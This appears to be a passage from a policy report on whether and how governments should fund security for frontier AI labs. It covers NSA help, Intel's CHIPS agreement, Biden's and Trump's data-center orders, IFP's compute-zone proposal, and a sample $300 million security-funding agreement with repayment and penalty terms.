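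Of these cases, the cryptography dispute comes closest to showing a link between help and control, because the NSA was protecting the labs while asking them to limit their research. The agency also knew what to ask the labs to stop because they had been open with it. That might make other labs less willing to accept NSA test attacks, which could reveal far more about unreleased work. A separate agency could handle protection, but VandeHei notes that the NSA has technical skills that other federal agencies lack.

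### When the government depends on the labs

Labs can also gain power over the government. If a few labs supply the models that agencies use every day, officials may tolerate weak security because they depend too heavily on those labs to cut one off. In June, the White House's own limits cut off parts of the NSA from Mythos 5, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*.

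The labs also know more about their models than the officials who oversee them, and they help write the standards. Tucker's article describes technology companies offering the administration ideas that would keep their federal contracts going. A security program would bring officials and labs into daily contact and could leave some officials hoping to work for the labs later. Companies may also use the state against one another. Amazon's models compete with Anthropic's, but Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic, so Jassy's warning about Fable 5 doesn't prove a commercial motive. A less scrupulous rival could still raise a similar alarm.

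Which side has more power depends partly on how quickly each can replace the other. By September, Vincent reported, the Pentagon had moved most of its classified AI work from Anthropic to other suppliers. A lab would probably need years to replace an SL5 site. The government would usually have more power, because several labs compete to supply it and only one government can supply the site. That could change if one lab pulled far ahead of the others.

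### Does early help make a takeover less likely?

Aschenbrenner argues that labs should accept tighter security early because the government will eventually demand it. Labs that improved step by step would lose less time than labs that had to adopt extreme measures all at once. Supporters of limited public funding can add that a well-protected lab is less likely to suffer the kind of theft that would make politicians call for a takeover.

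The cryptography dispute gives this some support. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the labs' work, which the labs now protect themselves, so weak security was one reason for asking them to stop the research. The NSA might have let it continue if it had trusted the labs' security, though it had other reasons to worry about code-breaking.

But public help could also make it easier for the government to take over a lab. As an invented example, suppose a lab without support has a 30 percent chance of a major theft, and the chance of a takeover is 50 percent after a theft and 5 percent otherwise. The total chance of a takeover is then 18.5 percent. If public help cut the chance of theft to 20 percent and changed nothing else, the total would fall to 14 percent. If it also made officials more able and willing to take over, raising the chance of a takeover to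 70 percent after a theft and 10 percent otherwise, the total would rise to 22 percent. Public help could therefore make a takeover more likely even if it made theft less likely.

The history that Aschenbrenner cites is not reassuring on this point. In 1939 and 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to keep their research on nuclear fission secret, and they eventually did. The US Army still took over the work in 1942, because it wanted the bomb and not because anyone had stolen the research. Unlike AI, fission research had no large commercial market to protect its independence. But better security would do little to prevent a takeover with that motive, and a government that already owned the labs' most secure buildings would find one easier.

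## Conditions a government could attach to its support

A written agreement could limit what officials may do in ordinary times, though it would not stop a government determined to take over a lab. It could also reduce waste and keep public money from giving one company an unfair advantage. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* describes the approach of the president's June 2026 order on AI security as voluntary. Conditions fit that approach because a company that dislikes them can turn down the support.

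### A menu of conditions

| Problem | Condition | What the agreement would require |
|---|---|---|
| Wasted money | Matching share | The company pays a fixed part of every bill |
| | Payment by results | The government holds back money until the site survives a test attack |
| | Repayment | The company returns money if its security later falls below the standard |
| Weak security | Stated level | The company reaches, for instance, SL4 by a set date |
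| | Independent testing | People who did not design or fund the defenses attack them |
| | Incident reports | The company reports break-ins within a set time |
| Unfair advantage | Published designs | Competitors may copy publicly funded designs, except details that would help an attacker |
| | Equal access | Any developer can rent space at the same price |
| State overreach | Limit on access | Officials see only what they need to check security |
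| | Public statute | Congress sets the main terms in an open law |
| | Court review | The company can challenge an official's decision before a judge |
| | End date | The support and the duties expire unless Congress renews them |

Matching shares and payment by results limit waste, though a lab can still collect money for protection it was going to buy anyway. A government could also require repayment if a lab's security lapses after it has been paid. A lab could, for example, pass a test in March and give 200 more employees access to the weights in April. An agreement might therefore run for five years, with the amount repayable falling by a fifth each year. A lab that received $150 million and let its security lapse after two years would owe $90 million.

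The promised security level has to cover every system that holds the model weights. If a lab promises SL4 for one building but keeps the same weights on its research network, the promise does little to protect them. The agreement also has to specify a version of the standard, because the SL5 draft is still changing. If officials later want stricter security, the government could pay the added cost, as it does when it changes the security requirements of a classified contract.

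*Promote and Protect America's AI Advantage* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the NSA, CISA and NIST help develop, implement and verify security for frontier AI facilities. These agencies have the right skills, but officials who helped to design a system may be reluctant to fail it, so the team that tests a lab's security by attacking it should be separate from the team that advises the lab. Requiring a lab to repay its grant after a break-in would give it a reason not to report the incident, so the penalty for hiding a break-in should be larger than the penalty for suffering one.

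The US government's investment in the chipmaker Intel offers useful wording for limits on government access. According to Intel, the government gets no "governance or information rights." A lab's agreement could let inspectors see access logs and network plans but not research plans or customers' data. It could also bar them from passing what they see to officials who buy or regulate AI.

Courts are slow and often defer to officials on national security. An end date takes effect without a court ruling, but it protects the lab only if the lab can manage without the support by then. If the government owns the site, the lab would need the right to buy it, or several years' notice to move.

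### Conditions that have nothing to do with theft

A government that pays for a lab's security can ask for other things in return. The strongest case is for safety testing, because a well-guarded model can still do harm when its owner uses it. Free security could also lead a lab to train a dangerous model that it would otherwise have dropped, and testing would help address that risk.

Profit-sharing would return some of the money to taxpayers. In the earlier two-company example, Company B takes $0.55 billion for an upgrade it would have bought anyway, and a share of its profits could recover part of that. But the same sum is barely enough to persuade Company A, which would refuse if it also expected to give up profits. The government could reduce this problem by claiming a share only of profits above a high threshold, but it might then wait years for any money from a lab that was still making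 losses.

Each extra condition gives a company another reason to decline the support, which would leave its security weak. Extra conditions also require inspectors, and politicians who dislike any one condition might oppose the whole agreement. A government could keep only the conditions that protect the model weights or address a risk that the support creates or worsens. Under that rule, it could require safety testing and equal access but not impose rules on wages or clean power, even if those rules were good policy.

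### How the terms of Intel's grants changed

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidizes American chip factories, came with strict conditions. According to IFP, applicants had to certify that they would not expand certain advanced manufacturing or research in countries such as China and Russia. They also had to show how they would protect their manufacturing secrets. The Commerce Department could demand regular security reports and take money back from companies that broke the rules.

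Under its November 2024 agreement, Intel received money only as its projects met agreed milestones. If a project's free cash flow (roughly, the cash left after running costs and investment) exceeded a threshold, Intel owed the government a percentage of the excess. The agreement also set workforce rules.

Nine months later the government became a shareholder and dropped most of these terms. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), an August 27 notice to investors, lists the milestones, the profit-sharing and the workforce rules that went beyond the law among the terms removed. Without these terms, the government lost a way to make Intel finish its factories. Intel received $5.7 billion at once, after certifying that it had already spent at least $7.865 billion on eligible costs.

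The limits on expanding chipmaking in certain foreign countries and on joint research with certain foreign entities stayed in place. Intel still cannot use the awards for dividends or share buybacks, and may have to repay money if it breaks these rules. The notice describes the surviving limits as requirements of the Act. The milestones and profit-sharing were terms of the agreement, which the two sides could change without a vote in Congress. According to the text Intel published, the agreement was an "other transaction," the same flexible type that the Pentagon used for its AI prototypes in 2025. A security duty for labs would probably last longer in a statute than in such an agreement.

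The new deal also shows how careless drafting can reward the wrong behavior. Intel put 158.7 million shares in escrow, where a third party holds them until both sides have met certain terms. The government receives these shares as it pays Intel $3.2 billion to make secure chips for the military. But if it never pays, whatever the reason, it still gets half of the shares, worth about $1.6 billion at the agreed price of $20 each.

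Intel may have had little choice about giving the government a 10% stake. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) relays a WIRED report that the Commerce Department told Intel the deal was not a negotiation. The documents behind the report come from a lawsuit that Intel shareholder Richard Paisner brought against the company's board and the department, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026). Paisner filed the suit in a Delaware federal court in April 2026 (Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al*, 2026), and the judge scheduled a hearing for December 10.

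In *Trump administration's dealing in companies is on shaky ground*, Taylor-Kale (2026) welcomes the lawsuit as a check that Congress has failed to provide. Taylor-Kale, a former Pentagon official in charge of industrial policy, counts about 30 government deals for stakes in companies.

A lab that has half finished a secure building and is waiting for the rest of its grant could face the same pressure, because it cannot easily refuse new demands. Congress could prevent this by forbidding agencies from asking for shares, or anything else the law does not mention, in return for money they have already awarded.

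### Federal land in return for security

In January 2025, six days before leaving office, President Biden signed an order close to what supporters of conditional help want. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), the Defense and Energy Departments would lease federal land to companies that wanted to build frontier AI data centers. The companies would own the data centers but would have to follow government security standards for buildings, equipment and data, including model weights.

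Under the order, the companies would have paid market rent for the land and covered every other cost, including the agencies' work on environmental reviews. The government was therefore offering a place to build and help with permits, but no cash subsidy, in return for better security.

To protect competition, it also required the two departments to consult the attorney general about the effect on the AI market before choosing the winning applicants. They were supposed to pick at least one group of small or medium-sized organizations if a qualified one applied, and to consider whether an applicant already had a federal site. The operators had to plan how to offer spare computing power to start-ups on equal terms.

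Only one of the ten sets of lease terms was about security standards. Another let the government keep out investors on national security grounds. Operators also had to match their electricity use, hour by hour, with new clean power, and to buy American-made chips where practicable or help qualify them for use. They had to cooperate with government evaluations of their models and, where appropriate, commit to supplying the models for national security work at market rates or better. That commitment would have given the state access to a lab's products as well as a say in its security.

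President Trump revoked the order in July 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) criticized the order's "pages of DEI and climate requirements," meaning rules on diversity and clean energy. It did not criticize the security standards, which ended with the order. A new president might have revoked the order anyway, but the extra conditions gave him an easy reason to do so.

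President Trump's order *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025) offers more support, with fewer conditions, than the Biden order it replaced. It directs agencies to provide federal land and the Commerce Department to start a financial support program, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives. Projects can qualify on national security grounds, but the order sets no standard for protecting model weights.

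The Energy Department invited bids for four sites that autumn, after the revocation, so it seems that Biden's lease terms never bound anyone there. Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power* describes the offers as "as is, where is" leases, with the developer responsible for building, running and eventually removing the project. The results have varied:

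- At Paducah in Kentucky, private companies plan to invest more than $100 billion in a campus due for completion in 2031. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) describes power plants and jobs but no duty to protect model weights.
- At Savannah River in South Carolina, any lease will depend on safety and security evaluations, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project* (2026).
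- At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the department is not accepting the proposals it had asked for (Pounds, in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*).

The government could still write security duties into individual leases. It would have more bargaining power before signing a lease than after the company had started building.

### Special compute zones

IFP wanted the Trump administration to replace Biden's order with a different deal with AI companies. IFP thought the order's security rules were too weak, its clean power requirements too strict, and its help with permits too vague. It proposed "special compute zones," where companies could quickly build AI clusters using at least 5 gigawatts of power, about 50 times as much as the largest clusters used at the time. The government would speed up permits, help finance new kinds of power plants, and use the Defense Production Act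 to prioritize orders for scarce turbines and transformers.

In return for government support, IFP's proposal would require the builders, operators and users of the data centers to invest in protection against the most sophisticated attackers. IFP lists existing standards that could serve as a baseline, including the top level of the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors and the strictest FedRAMP rules for cloud services. It admits that these standards would not stop the best state hackers, so government agencies would also provide services much like those in Nevo's plan.

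The exchange would work mainly because it saves companies time. IFP estimated that an Nvidia H100 chip costs about $550 a year in electricity and about $11,250 a year in hardware. Even free power would reduce the combined cost by less than 5 percent, but a company that gets power two years early can use its chips that much sooner. Because every company in the zones would have to meet the same security rules, none would fall behind the others there by spending more on protection.

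However, the government would lose most of its influence once the power plant was running, because it could hardly cut off a lab's electricity to punish poor security. It could instead release power in stages, with each new gigawatt depending on the result of the last security test. IFP suggests a similar approach for energy loans, with the government paying them out as a project reaches agreed benchmarks. IFP's purpose was to share the early risks of construction, but the benchmarks could include security.

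In a March 2025 submission, the Institute for Progress (2025) again urged the federal government to tie its assistance to security requirements. Trump's order four months later offered much of the help the institute had asked for, but did not require better protection of model weights in return.

### A sample agreement for a $300 million facility

Suppose the government agrees to pay half the cost of a $300 million secure inference data center. It pays $30 million when it approves the design, $60 million when the company completes the building, and $60 million when the site passes a government test attack. The company pays the other $150 million and any overruns.

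| Result | Company's cost | Government's cost | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site passes | 150 | 150 | A tested facility |
| The site fails, then passes after $20 million of repairs | 170 | 150 | A tested facility, but late |
| The site fails and the company gives up | 210 | 90 | A building that falls short of the standard |
| The same, but the company has to repay the earlier sums | 300 | 0 | No secure facility |

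The repayment clause gives the company more reason to fix a failure, because it raises the cost of giving up from the last $60 million to $150 million. Without the clause, the company has no financial reason to spend more than $60 million on repairs. It would therefore make repairs costing $100 million only with the clause, unless it had other reasons to want a secure site.

If the site fails the test, the government loses time, perhaps three years spent waiting for a safe place to run its most sensitive models, even if it gets all its money back. Its hackers should therefore test parts of the site during construction, when mistakes are cheaper to correct.

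The government could strengthen the incentive by holding back more money until the end, but this would increase the company's risk. Once the building is complete, officials could save $60 million by declaring that it had failed. Skilled attackers with unlimited time will probably find some weakness in any site, so the two sides would need to agree beforehand on what counts as a failure. For example, the testers might get 90 days and the access of an ordinary employee, and the site would fail only if they removed a file that stands in for the weights. An outside panel could settle disputes.

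Paying exactly half also has a legal drawback. Under the July 2025 order in the Federal Register, agencies presume that they do not substantially control a project if federal aid covers less than 50 percent of its cost, which can spare the project a federal environmental review. The sample agreement would qualify for this presumption if the government paid $149 million instead of $150 million. Even then, someone could argue that detailed security conditions amounted to control.

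### Penalties that a lab would take seriously

A government's harshest threat is to stop protecting a lab that breaks its promises, but the lab may not believe it. In the earlier example of Company A, outsiders would bear nine times as much harm as the company if the government withdrew its protection. The company's managers know this, so they can expect the government to keep protecting it. The threat becomes less believable as the lab's models become more important to the country.

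Other penalties can hurt the company without exposing its weights.

| Penalty | What the company loses | What the state loses | When it works best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Up to the legal limit | Little, apart from the cost of the case | The law defines the violation clearly |
| Repayment | At most the support it received | Little | The company has cash and received the money recently |
| Loss of contracts | Government revenue and some prestige | Access to the model | Other suppliers offer something similar |
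| End of protection | Some security | Some of the public's security | The lab can quickly replace the protection |

For a leading lab, most of these losses would be small. Repaying $150 million would take about three days' revenue from a company that brings in $19 billion a year. Losing a defense contract would hardly hurt the company either, although the security framework required by section 1513 could put more contracts at risk. Even the maximum fine that Mitch and colleagues suggest, which would be $380 million for this company, might not deter it if it expected to gain more by releasing a model a few weeks early.

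Losing future benefits could be a stronger deterrent. A government could refuse a lab its next power permit or a place in the next secure site while still guarding the lab's existing weights. It could also continue the protection and charge the company for it, though officials would then have a larger role inside the lab.

Penalties are more believable if officials cannot easily waive them. For example, the law could make repayment automatic after two failed tests, with an independent body certifying the results. A government that deals with several labs has another reason to enforce its terms, because if it lets one lab off, the others will expect the same.

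The lab also faces the risk that the government will break its promises. Intel's *Form 8-K* (August 22, 2025) warned investors that the courts or Congress could find the company's deal with the government invalid, and that the funding depended on Congress providing the money. The Commerce Department can change the terms on its own to comply with new federal laws, and no other agency has promised to support the deal. Intel added that enforcing an agreement against a government is "inherently uncertain."

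A lab could ask the government to put the final payment in escrow before construction starts. An outside panel would release the money once the site passed its test, so officials could not withhold it by unfairly failing the site.
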